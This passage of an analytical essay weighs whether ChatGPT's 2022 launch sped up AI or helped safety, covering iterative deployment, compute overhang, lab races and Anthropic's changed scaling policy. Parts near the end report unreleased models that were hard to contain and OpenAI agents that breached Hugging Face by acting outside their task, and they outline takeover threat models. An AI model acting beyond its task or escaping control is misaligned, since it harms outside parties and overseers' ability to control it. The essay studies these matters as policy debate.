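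A gain of just over 2% is small, and it could easily disappear, since it depends on a year of a recruit's work being worth as much as a year of an existing researcher's. If even a modest share of the essential work has to be done in sequence, nine lost weeks could matter more than 120 researcher-years. But the example makes it hard to claim that the launch greatly reduced the total amount of safety research before AGI.

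### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now do some of the safety work, which could make later preparation time much more productive. Anthropic's alignment managers would have given up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. If that was the most they would give up, they thought the assistants made each researcher 11% to 33% more productive. The safety field's headcount grows by about the same percentage in a year or less, and the assistants have improved since then.

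Such gains depend on how good the models are, not on the date, so they add to Christiano's case. If ChatGPT brought each later model forward by nine weeks, researchers will still have each generation of assistant for the same length of time before AGI. They will lose nine weeks of work with weaker assistants or none.

But the companies also use these assistants to build more capable systems, which could shorten the late period when research is most useful. In the illustration, suppose that period still begins four years after the release but lasts one year instead of two. Researchers would then need to be more than twice as productive to do the same amount of work, a much larger gain than Anthropic's poll found. Soares expected only a handful of years, with luck, between the first rudimentary AGI and the point when it is too late.

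One commenter on *A note about differential technological development* described a solution called "alignment escape velocity". Researchers would start with methods good enough to align current systems, and those systems could then help develop methods for the next generation before anyone built it. This would not require a complete theory of alignment at the start. The commenter expected it to require companies to hold off building systems they don't yet know how to align, so it also depends on cooperation.

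More AI labour also helps only if somebody can organise it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Its example is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work together on one project. Better coordination could turn some of what Soares calls serial work into parallel work, so losing months would do less harm. It would also help capabilities research, to which companies can devote far more computing power.

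If AI systems end up doing most alignment research, the launch's effect on the number of human researchers will matter less, and so will the weeks they lost to it in 2023. But people with enough experience to tell whether an AI's alignment research is right may then be the scarcest, which would make the early recruits even more valuable.

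## Is OpenAI right that early and gradual release is safer?

OpenAI defends ChatGPT's release as part of *iterative deployment*, its policy of releasing successive systems to the public so that society and the company can adapt. This argument holds up fairly well as a case for letting the public try a weak chatbot in 2022. But Altman also argued that the world would be safer if AGI came soon, and that claim looks much weaker after nearly four years of rising investment.

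### What Altman argued in early 2023

In an interview with the journalist Connie Loizos in January 2023, Altman said the most responsible approach was to introduce AI very gradually, so that institutions and policymakers could learn what it could and couldn't do. He called ChatGPT "a very weak and imperfect system" that OpenAI would improve a little at a time. Schools were already worrying about cheating, and he thought it better to start dealing with such problems while the stakes were low than to release several years of progress at once.

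The public's reaction confused him. Developers had been able to use the underlying model for about ten months, and he had expected one of them to turn it into a chatbot. One forum commenter pointed out that OpenAI had long banned its customers from most interesting uses of chatbots. Gradual release to developers had prepared hardly anyone else, so the public experienced years of steady progress as a single leap. Probably the best argument for the launch itself is that this leap would have been bigger if OpenAI had waited for GPT-4.

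Altman set out OpenAI's policy of early and gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so society would do better to try things and correct them than to plan in a vacuum. He also argued that releasing weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which people have "one shot to get it right". He accepted that the balance of benefits and risks could shift, for example if releases sped up an unsafe race, and wrote that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind partly agrees with Altman's case for gradual release.

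The more surprising part of his argument was about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. AGI may arrive soon or late, and takeoff may be slow or fast, which gives four combinations.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | Little time before AGI, more time to respond during takeoff | Little time before or during takeoff |
| **AGI late** | The most time in total | A long time to prepare, then a sudden change |

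Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought early AGI with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four. That is odd at first sight, because late AGI with a slow takeoff gives people more time. Later in 2023, two writers outside OpenAI tried to state the argument as strongly as they could, although neither fully accepted it. They agreed that late and slow would be better if people could simply choose it. In their reconstruction, the case for early AGI is that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely:

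- A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one. Governments have time to react, and researchers can use each generation of AI to help align the next, provided that no generation is too far ahead of the last.
- A slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier. All were Western and most took AI risk seriously, so they might agree to slow down. If AGI comes later, there may be more companies to persuade, and more unused computing power to feed a sudden jump.
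- Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can study powerful systems, legislators can respond to real events and the public can get used to the technology.
- It can therefore be safer to give up some time before AGI in exchange for more time during takeoff.

On this view, withholding a system may also be dangerous, because the public gets a bigger shock if another company releases something similar a year later.

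Few people dispute that a slow takeoff would be safer. The value of late research time is more controversial, since Christiano's view of safety research supports it but Soares's emphasis on serial time counts against it. The main problem is the claim that early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely.

### Overhang in numbers

*Overhang* is unused potential that could later produce a sudden jump. It can be computing power that nobody has yet bought or used for AI, or unnoticed abilities in existing models.

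Suppose the price of computing halves every year, and a small budget buys one unit of computing power today. A large budget is eight times the small one. Training a system that alarms people takes 8 units, and training a dangerous one takes 64. The table compares three ways of spending.

| Spending | Alarming system | Dangerous system | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large budget from the start, then no increase | Now | In 3 years | 3 years |
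| Small budget until the alarming system appears, then an eightfold rise over a year | In 3 years | In 3 years 9 months | 9 months |
| Large budget from the start, then doubling every year | Now | In 18 months | 18 months |

With a fixed large budget, early and gradual release brings the dangerous system nine months sooner than waiting and then rushing would, but it gives people an extra two and a quarter years of warning. Altman was defending this trade-off, and it looks like a good one.

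The argument for early release assumes that spending stops rising. If early success persuades investors to keep doubling the budget, people still get more warning than they would if development were delayed and then rushed, but the dangerous system arrives more than two years sooner. Whether the extra warning justifies the earlier arrival depends almost entirely on how much more useful time is shortly before the dangerous system arrives than it is earlier on.

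The years since 2023 look more like the bottom row. The surge in chip sales also suggests that overhang was not small when Altman wrote. Investors had a great deal of money that they had not yet spent on AI chips, which one forum commenter asked about at the time. If AGI had been very near in 2023, it would have arrived while companies could still greatly increase their use of computing power.

OpenAI then worked to raise the limit. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* noted that by October 2025 the company had announced a massive building programme with Nvidia, AMD, Samsung, Oracle and others. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), recorded at a conference held by the payments company Stripe, Altman called the industry's expansion the most expensive infrastructure project in history. He thought demand for intelligence was "effectively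 uncapped" if the price was low enough.

A commenter had already asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would raise money to make more chips. A partial answer is that chips put straight into use don't pile up for a later jump, so progress stays fairly smooth. But more chips also make progress faster, and Altman's argument depended on progress being slow.

Undiscovered improvements to algorithms can also create an overhang. Scott Alexander describes this risk in his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a critical response to Altman's essay. If researchers leave easy improvements undiscovered, a fairly clever AI might later find them all and quickly become far cleverer without more hardware. If researchers find them now, further progress depends on buying more computers, which is slow and conspicuous. This is a reason to do research early, which doesn't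 require releasing a chatbot.

The launch more plausibly reduced the overhang of unnoticed abilities, because it showed the public what GPT-3.5 could do. Unnoticed abilities still accumulate, though. In late 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense", and estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about fortyfold a year. If that rate also applied in the winter of 2022–23, and OpenAI had waited fifteen weeks for GPT-4, the price of GPT-3.5's abilities would have fallen by about two thirds before most people had tried them. So the launch did make the public's introduction to AI more gradual, but it started that introduction only months earlier.

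### Can a company choose a slow takeoff?

OpenAI could bring AGI closer by spending more and publishing impressive results, but it had much less control over what would happen afterwards. A commenter on the reconstruction objected that the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, and that if companies could simply choose a slow one, "everything would be much easier". Nobody knew how fast a takeoff the technology would allow. In another discussion that year, a participant said plausible estimates of the time from AI that substantially speeds up research to technology advanced enough to enclose a star ranged from two months to 20 years.

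Another commenter replied that a company can still choose the policy that does best on average, and gave an example with two possible worlds. In the first, alignment is hard and takeoff is fast whatever companies do, so hurrying lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the second, overhang matters a lot and alignment is merely tricky, so hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, hurrying raises the average from 3% to 25%. Hurrying remains the better policy as long as the second world's probability is above about 2%.

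The method is sound, but the result depends on the guess that hurrying could add 45 percentage points. Suppose instead that hurrying subtracts three points if takeoff is fast anyway and adds two if overhang matters. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if the probability that overhang matters is above 60%. Bringing AGI forward by a few weeks can't have had effects as large as the commenter assumes, in either direction.

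The other reason for expecting early AGI to be safer was coordination between companies. In 2023, one critic accepted that short timelines might make cooperation easier, but only if companies were trying to cooperate, and thought ChatGPT had shortened timelines while making cooperation harder. The launch added few competitors at the frontier, but it pushed the existing ones to compete publicly sooner and gave them a stronger commercial reason to keep going.

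Alexander considered a related defence, in which careful companies build a lead of perhaps two years and then use it to slow down just before dangerous systems arrive. He doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. He wrote that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's advances, so the research had "just moved everyone forward together". Anthropic and Google both later caught up with OpenAI, which supports his doubt.

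OpenAI's leaders have asked for cooperation since 2023, when Altman and two colleagues suggested that companies might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki also signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the American government to pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November he asked rival labs to agree on limits for their most powerful models, but he named neither a first limit nor a date for it, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The small number of companies in 2023 may have made agreement easy,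 but they have made little use of that opportunity.

### Small steps or fast steps

Releasing AI gradually doesn't require a company to develop it quickly. Under the truly gradual policy Alexander described, a company would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. Instead, OpenAI was about to follow ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot with GPT-4, all within a few months. He thought nobody believed society had even partly adapted to any of these.

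He also listed what would have to go right for the faster plan to work. Hurrying now would have to leave more time later, a little extra time later would have to be worth losing a lot of time now, and everyone involved would have to behave well. Companies would have to give up profitable products to use their lead, and governments would have to respond sensibly to a crisis. He was sceptical of all of it. Alignment researchers told him they already had plenty of work to do on existing models, and one thought the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

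In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a smaller version of GPT-2, an earlier language model, because it was concerned that the full version would be abused. By 2025 the company was describing this as "outsized caution" that came from expecting AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. He said many safety experts had appreciated its caution, given what people knew at the time. His example shows that a company can release a model in stages and still move slowly.

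Altman has recognised part of the problem. He told a student in Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024) that he was increasingly worried about releasing more capable models responsibly. He said OpenAI would probably have to replace large updates every couple of years with smaller, more frequent ones and watch more closely how people used them, though it did not yet know how to do that. Smaller updates would make each change less of a shock, but they wouldn't give anyone more time unless OpenAI also slowed its overall progress.

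The account of ChatGPT's launch also raises doubts about the policy. Iterative deployment may explain why OpenAI was willing to put a weak chatbot online, but OpenAI seems to have chosen the date because of a rumour about Anthropic. Several forum users suspected that Altman's preference for short timelines was a justification for what he wanted to do anyway. Even if they are right, his argument could still be sound. One commenter questioned whether short timelines were OpenAI's strategy at all, since its GPT-4 paper described postponing the release to reduce acceleration.

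### Altman's later statements

Altman hoped in 2023 for a short wait and a slow takeoff. His later statements suggest that he got the short wait.

In December 2025, Sam Altman told the television host Jimmy Fallon that he was worried about the "rate of change" in the world (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*). He said that no other technology had spread so fast, that people needed time to adapt and give their opinions, and that "you could imagine us getting that wrong". Iterative deployment was supposed to solve this problem. By then, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

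Altman went further two months later at Express Adda, a public conversation in New Delhi held alongside an AI summit. He said it was "going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought", and called this stressful. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes the remark from the recording. He explained that OpenAI's internal models were speeding up its own research. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) described his comments as among his most direct on how soon AI might rival people. At the Stripe event that spring, he agreed that "we are somehow in the takeoff". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that by July he was saying the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived.

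Altman sells AI, so he has a reason to make it sound powerful. "Faster than I originally thought" could still mean years, and he has been calmer about the effects on society. He told The Indian Express that change in people's jobs "won't be as fast as some people in society predict", according to NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*. He may be right about both, since companies often take years to reorganise around a new technology. But if AI improves quickly while society changes slowly, society is falling behind, whatever the release policy.

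AI progress has fit the hope that it would come without sudden jumps better than the hope that it would be slow. Iterative deployment may have helped a little to prevent jumps, though progress was already fairly smooth before ChatGPT.

### Models the public can't see

Frequent releases prevent surprises only if the public models are close to the best ones that exist, and they were never quite the best. Altman recalled at the Stripe event that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about eight months before releasing it. So when ChatGPT introduced the public to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's staff had been using a much better model for about four months. Almost nobody outside the company knew about it, and the staff sometimes wondered whether they were "engaging in collective psychosis". Altman's story is quite good evidence for one of OpenAI's arguments, that people who work in secret lose the feedback that keeps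 their judgement sound.

An eight-month delay matters more as progress speeds up. When the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every seven months, a model eight months ahead could handle tasks about 2.2 times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, it could handle tasks about 6.3 times as long. The gap would grow even if the company became no more secretive.

By November 2026 the gap between unreleased and public models was apparently large. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public, and some thought the companies should stop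 training new ones. The sources were anonymous and the article didn't measure the gap, but there is public evidence of what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Unreleased models have also caused harm. Mills reported that they breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that the OpenAI agents involved had followed a rule against manipulating people but had clearly taken other actions outside their task. Hugging Face had no chance to adapt to models that nobody outside OpenAI could use. As models do more of AI companies' research, more of the risk will arise before release.

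This leaves OpenAI with a dilemma that its 2023 policy did little to resolve. Releasing the strongest models might be dangerous, but keeping them inside the company would leave the public less prepared for them. Altman wrote that OpenAI would change course if the balance shifted, so holding models back now is consistent with what he promised. But it means that iterative deployment, which worked best when models were weak, helps least with the systems that people were originally worried about.

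An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI also maintains that people are still in charge of its research. Fortune (2026) reported its statement that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and that more than half of the successful tasks taking its agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. These are reasonable answers to the fear that OpenAI has lost control of its research, but they don't help outsiders prepare.

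Pachocki gives a better reason to keep building and releasing strong models, which is that defenders need them. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is little time to secure critical infrastructure with the best models available. He also warned that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. After nearly four years of gradual release, he was concerned that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. People might have been even less prepared without ChatGPT, but his concern is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have been adapting as AI improved.

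OpenAI's most direct reply to the gap is to publish more about its models. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released internal measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text, although this would show competitors where the company stood. The scores, for which lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc. With that seemingly small drop, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who praised the company for publishing so much useful data but wasn't sure that these scores were the right measure for pacing development.

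Such figures can warn governments that a much stronger model exists, but they are a poor substitute for using it. OpenAI originally argued for releasing ChatGPT on the grounds that people learn by experience. A company could also keep the gap small by training new models more slowly, which would give the public and its own safety testers time to catch up. Pachocki's proposed limits could have that effect if rival labs accepted them.

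## Why do the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind see both harm and benefit?

Before ChatGPT came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each ran a lab that had a working chatbot but had not released it to the public. Both men have since regretted the race that followed, and both have named ways the world benefited. They have first-hand knowledge, but they also run two of OpenAI's main competitors, so each has a reason to tell the story in a certain way.

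### Why Anthropic held Claude back

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 staff and had just finished training Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* (TIME, 2024) that Amodei knew releasing it could bring fame and money, but he worried about the consequences and chose to keep testing it internally. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

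Anthropic's explanation for not releasing Claude sooner has shifted a little over the years. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before Claude's release, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research, and that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. In early 2025, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company had been unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to be the one that started a race. A year later he mentioned only the race, which he had feared would leave too little time to build such systems safely.

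These accounts are compatible, because a company afraid of starting a race would also wait for public systems to catch up, to avoid a jump in what the public can see. But the emphasis has moved toward the more public-spirited reason.

Amodei gave his fullest verdict on the decision to hold back Claude in a conversation with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, transcribed in The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026). He said the world "probably gained a few months" and that the decision was very expensive for Anthropic, which probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. The dates roughly support him. He puts the delay at about six months, from late summer 2022 to March 2023, but ChatGPT came out three months in, and from then on a race was under way with or without Claude. Delaying the race by three months may not have delayed AGI by as much, and word of Claude may have hastened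 ChatGPT's release.

In 2024 Amodei was less sure about the decision. He told Perrigo that he suspected it was right, but "it's not totally clear-cut". Perrigo found this understandable, since a race had begun anyway and the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Perrigo also credited ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. In 2026 Amodei told Kamath that technical work on controlling AI had gone slightly better than he expected, but he was disappointed that the public still didn't recognise the risks and governments hadn't acted on them. If he is right, the launch did less good by alerting regulators than it seemed to in 2024.

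He has been firmer about another benefit of releasing models. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people use it. Researchers and government testers can try to make it misbehave before release, but they can't prove it never will. Anthropic could therefore learn only so much from its months of private testing, and learning more required a public release, either by Anthropic or by someone else.

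### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei compared his choice in 2022 to the *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game theory problem, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate. Hassabis made the same comparison at Stanford in a conversation transcribed in McDowell (2026). He said that making a system safer takes longer than just releasing it, so a lab that skips the extra work gains an advantage.

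Suppose two labs have each built a chatbot, and each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to release it now or wait. The payoffs below are invented, and lab A's are listed first.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lab A does better by releasing, whether lab B waits (4 instead of 3) or releases (1 instead of 0). The same is true for lab B, so both have reason to release, which leaves them with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by waiting. By Amodei's account, in the autumn of 2022 Anthropic was heading for the top right cell, where one lab waits and the other releases.

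A penalty for early release can fix this, but only if it applies to both labs. If the penalty is 1.5 points, waiting is the better choice whatever the other lab does. A lab gets 3 by waiting and 2.5 by releasing if the other lab waits, and 0 by waiting and −0.5 by releasing if the other lab releases. If only lab A faces the penalty, lab A waits, lab B releases and lab A gets nothing. A lab that promises on its own to hold back is in effect penalising only itself. Amodei told Perrigo he wanted to change the incentives so that there was no dilemma. Both he and Hassabis have called for regulation, which Hassabis thinks must be light and able to adapt quickly.

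The dilemma describes the years after ChatGPT better than it describes the launch. A lab can't knowingly betray its rivals for a large gain it doesn't expect. OpenAI's employees bet on a modest number of users, and Hassabis says none of the labs expected a chatbot with such obvious flaws to become so popular. After ChatGPT's success, everyone could see how much a lab could gain by moving first or lose by waiting.

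### What Hassabis would have preferred

Hassabis was uneasy about the speed of AI development before ChatGPT launched. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, recalls interviewing him a few weeks before the launch. Hassabis advised against moving fast and breaking things, and likened some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

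In August 2025, Demis Hassabis told The Guardian that he would have kept AI in the lab for longer. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) reports that he also said the leading labs already had systems similar to ChatGPT but held them back because of faults such as making things up. He said nobody had fully understood how useful people would find them, and he took this as a lesson about being "a bit too close to your own technology". On this account, Google waited largely because it thought the product wasn't good enough, so its restraint is weaker evidence of concern about a race than Anthropic's.

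The video journalist Cleo Abram read Hassabis's remark back to him in April 2026 and asked what the world had gained and lost. In the transcript published by Versolexis, he described an ideal in which the best scientists worked together on AGI, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and understood each step before taking the next. That might have taken "maybe a decade or even two decades longer". He said people wouldn't have had to wait that long for the benefits, because labs could have built more specialised systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. At Stanford, in the transcript McDowell published that June, Hassabis put the delay at perhaps ten years.

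What the world got, he told Abram, was a ferocious commercial race with rivalry between the United States and China on top. But he also listed benefits:

- Progress is much faster, which is good for all the good uses of AI.
- Members of the public can use systems only three to six months behind the ones in the labs, and so learn what AI can and can't do.
- Society can adapt in steps, where otherwise AGI might have arrived as a shock. (Altman defends OpenAI's releases in the same way.)
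- Millions of users find faults that no company's own testing would reveal.

His point about speed fits poorly with the rest of his answer, since he would have accepted a delay of ten or twenty years in exchange for more care. Speed also matters less if he is right about specialised systems. AlphaFold, which is nothing like AGI, has predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins. If similar tools could deliver most of the medical benefits, patients would lose fairly little from a slower route to AGI. But if cures need general systems, a great many people could die because of the delay, which makes the slower route he prefers much less attractive.

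Hassabis's ten or twenty years also can't be an estimate of the effect of ChatGPT's launch. He was comparing the actual world with one in which the leading scientists cooperate and nobody races to sell a general chatbot. Cancelling one launch in November 2022 would not have produced that world, and Hassabis doesn't claim it would. He had expected AI to need one to three more breakthroughs before it mastered language, but transformers and some reinforcement learning were enough. AI then became a product that companies could improve with money and engineering. That explanation is close to Christiano's emphasis on fundamentals, and it implies that some company would have started selling chatbots before long. Hassabis regrets the commercial course of AI as a whole, which also produced the benefits he lists. Most of those benefits would have followed even if ChatGPT had instead launched alongside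 GPT-4.

### Cautious companies in a race

Both men's companies joined the race. Anthropic released Claude on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, and its Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable public system at its release in March 2024. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the company's 2023 statement, one commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter was scared that OpenAI and Anthropic, both supposedly focused on safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other.

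Anthropic argued in its defence in 2023 that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

Google DeepMind has also made compromises. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 forum post critical of several companies, it went weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model and then produced one with little detail. When Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis secured a promise that its AI would never serve military purposes, but Google now sells that AI to armed forces. He defended the change by saying the world had become more dangerous. Hassabis would rather work at a CERN for AI, but Perrigo pointed out that only a few technology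 giants have the computing power to build AGI, which gives Google leverage over him.

The most damaging criticism concerns Anthropic's promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original safety policy committed it to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't first put adequate protections in place. Amodei said in early 2025 that Anthropic's commitments had held up pretty well so far. Anthropic gave up the unilateral commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In a transcript dated the same day, Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic tries not to make too many promises and to keep the ones it makes. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, had warned in TIME two years earlier that such voluntary policies could easily give way to the profit motive.

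Anthropic replied, in line with the payoff table, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, telling TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that Amodei and Hassabis had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones.

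The events of 2022 support this reply, since Anthropic waited and the race started anyway. But Amodei also says that waiting gained the world a few months, so one company's restraint had some value. He could answer that only a few companies had such a model in 2022 and the public race hadn't begun, whereas a company that paused in 2026 would leave several rivals already competing. That answer is reasonable, but it makes being first look worse than joining in, because OpenAI can't justify launching ChatGPT by pointing to a public race already under way. Anthropic also conceded that, when it changed the policy, the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen.

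Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix for promises that apply only if Anthropic can be confident that competitors are doing the same. In game theory, conditional promises have a better chance of working than unilateral ones when the same labs face the same choice repeatedly. With the payoffs above, a lab that breaks an agreement to wait gains 1 point immediately, but loses 2 points in every later round if its rival never waits again. The lab has no reason to break the agreement as long as a point in the next round is worth at least a third of a point now. But each lab has to be able to see what the other is doing, and much of what matters happens inside the companies.

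### How far to trust them

The researcher Andy Matuschak objected that Anthropic's 2023 statement didn't discuss incentives, although the company's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous ones to accelerate. Its leaders also have incentives when they describe the past. The story of the withheld chatbot is a large part of Anthropic's reputation for caution, which makes people in AI safety more willing to trust the company. A similar story lets Hassabis explain why Google came second without admitting that OpenAI was simply quicker.

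Kamath raised this with Amodei, saying that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good. Amodei asked him to judge Anthropic by its actions and said that warning about the dangers of its own models was not an effective marketing strategy. That is hard to reconcile with what his co-founder Jack Clark told Perrigo in 2024, that Anthropic's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". Nvidia, in a statement to Fortune (2025), accused Anthropic of wanting regulation to shut out competitors. Amodei has a better answer to that charge. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

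Actions that cost money are better evidence than words, and holding Claude back in the summer of 2022 probably cost Anthropic billions. But nobody knew how much was at stake until ChatGPT succeeded, so the decision shows that Amodei would risk a promising launch to be cautious, not that he would knowingly give up a fortune. By the time Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, everyone could see how much money was involved.

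Hindsight is more of a concern for their estimates than for their general attitudes. Hassabis gave his warning before the launch, and Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had kept Claude for research, long before it was clear who would win the consumer market. Amodei's "few months" and Hassabis's "decade or even two" came years later, and neither man explained how he reached his figure.

Amodei and Hassabis are both good sources on what their labs had built by 2022 and the commercial pressure they have felt since. They are most believable when they say things that don't help them, such as when Amodei doubts his own decision or Hassabis credits a rival for a product his own side had underestimated. But they know no more than anyone else about what would have happened without ChatGPT, and neither has said whether its launch made a catastrophe more or less likely.

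## Did the warning to the public outweigh the speed-up?

Andrew Critch thinks AI will probably end humanity, but that OpenAI made this less likely because its products gave the public something concrete to argue about. His estimates explain why public debate matters so much to him. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, he gave humanity less than a 10% chance of surviving the next fifty years without a major international effort to control how AI is used, and about 20% overall. Together, these figures imply that he puts the chance of such an effort at 11% or more, and that more than half of the overall chance of survival comes from scenarios where it happens.

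Critch also expects a different disaster from the one that most alignment research is meant to prevent. He put the risk from a single AI escaping control at 15% to 25%, and the risk from a slower failure at about 50%. In the slower failure, AI systems obey their owners, but people gradually lose control of the world economy, and pollution, depleted resources and armed conflict kill everyone. Research that makes each system obedient would not prevent that, so losing a few weeks of it matters less in his account than in Soares's.

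A commenter on the post was even more enthusiastic, calling ChatGPT by far the best thing to happen to discussion of AI risk since the "Sequences", the essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky that founded the LessWrong forum. In the commenter's view, people had stopped treating AI as pure science fiction and had seen from the chatbot's failures that AI was hard to control. The commenter had once found it plausible that nobody could convince the public of the risk until AGI was too close for society to respond, but now doubted that.

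Critch thought people who blamed OpenAI were "shooting the messenger", and that the criticism would teach other companies to say less in public. The commenter who accused OpenAI of using up three to seven years thought the company didn't deserve credit for raising the alarm, because it had helped cause the trouble.

Critch's treatment of Microsoft is harder to defend. He wanted regulators to ban it from training large models because of its "reckless deployment" of AI, and its behaviour had led him to raise his risk estimate for a single runaway AI from 10–15% to 15–25%. But Microsoft's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, and one reader thought anyone could have predicted where the partnership would lead. If OpenAI shares the blame, its net effect on safety looks much worse. However, most of the increase in Critch's estimate must reflect what he learned about how companies behave, since one rude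 chatbot can't have done so much damage by itself.

### What the pessimists think of OpenAI

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. He and Soares now expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone if people build it with anything like present methods. They argue that developers don't understand what goals their training produces. A superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would, in their view, use the planet's resources in ways that leave no room for people, and nobody could stop it.

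Yudkowsky's opinion of OpenAI predates ChatGPT. In an interview excerpted by the quotation site Quotewise, he said that people once held a conference about the risk of an AI disaster and that it led to OpenAI, "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought the founders were worried about secret elites getting AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it. His criticism is of the company's founding in 2015, so someone who shares it could still think that releasing a chatbot seven years later did some good.

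MIRI (2024) wrote that the world isn't ready for AI smarter than humans and that "rushing ahead will very likely cause human extinction". It quoted Yudkowsky from late 2021: "I consider the present gameboard to look incredibly grim". ChatGPT, released about a year later, didn't cause this pessimism and couldn't have deepened it much.

### A glimmer of hope

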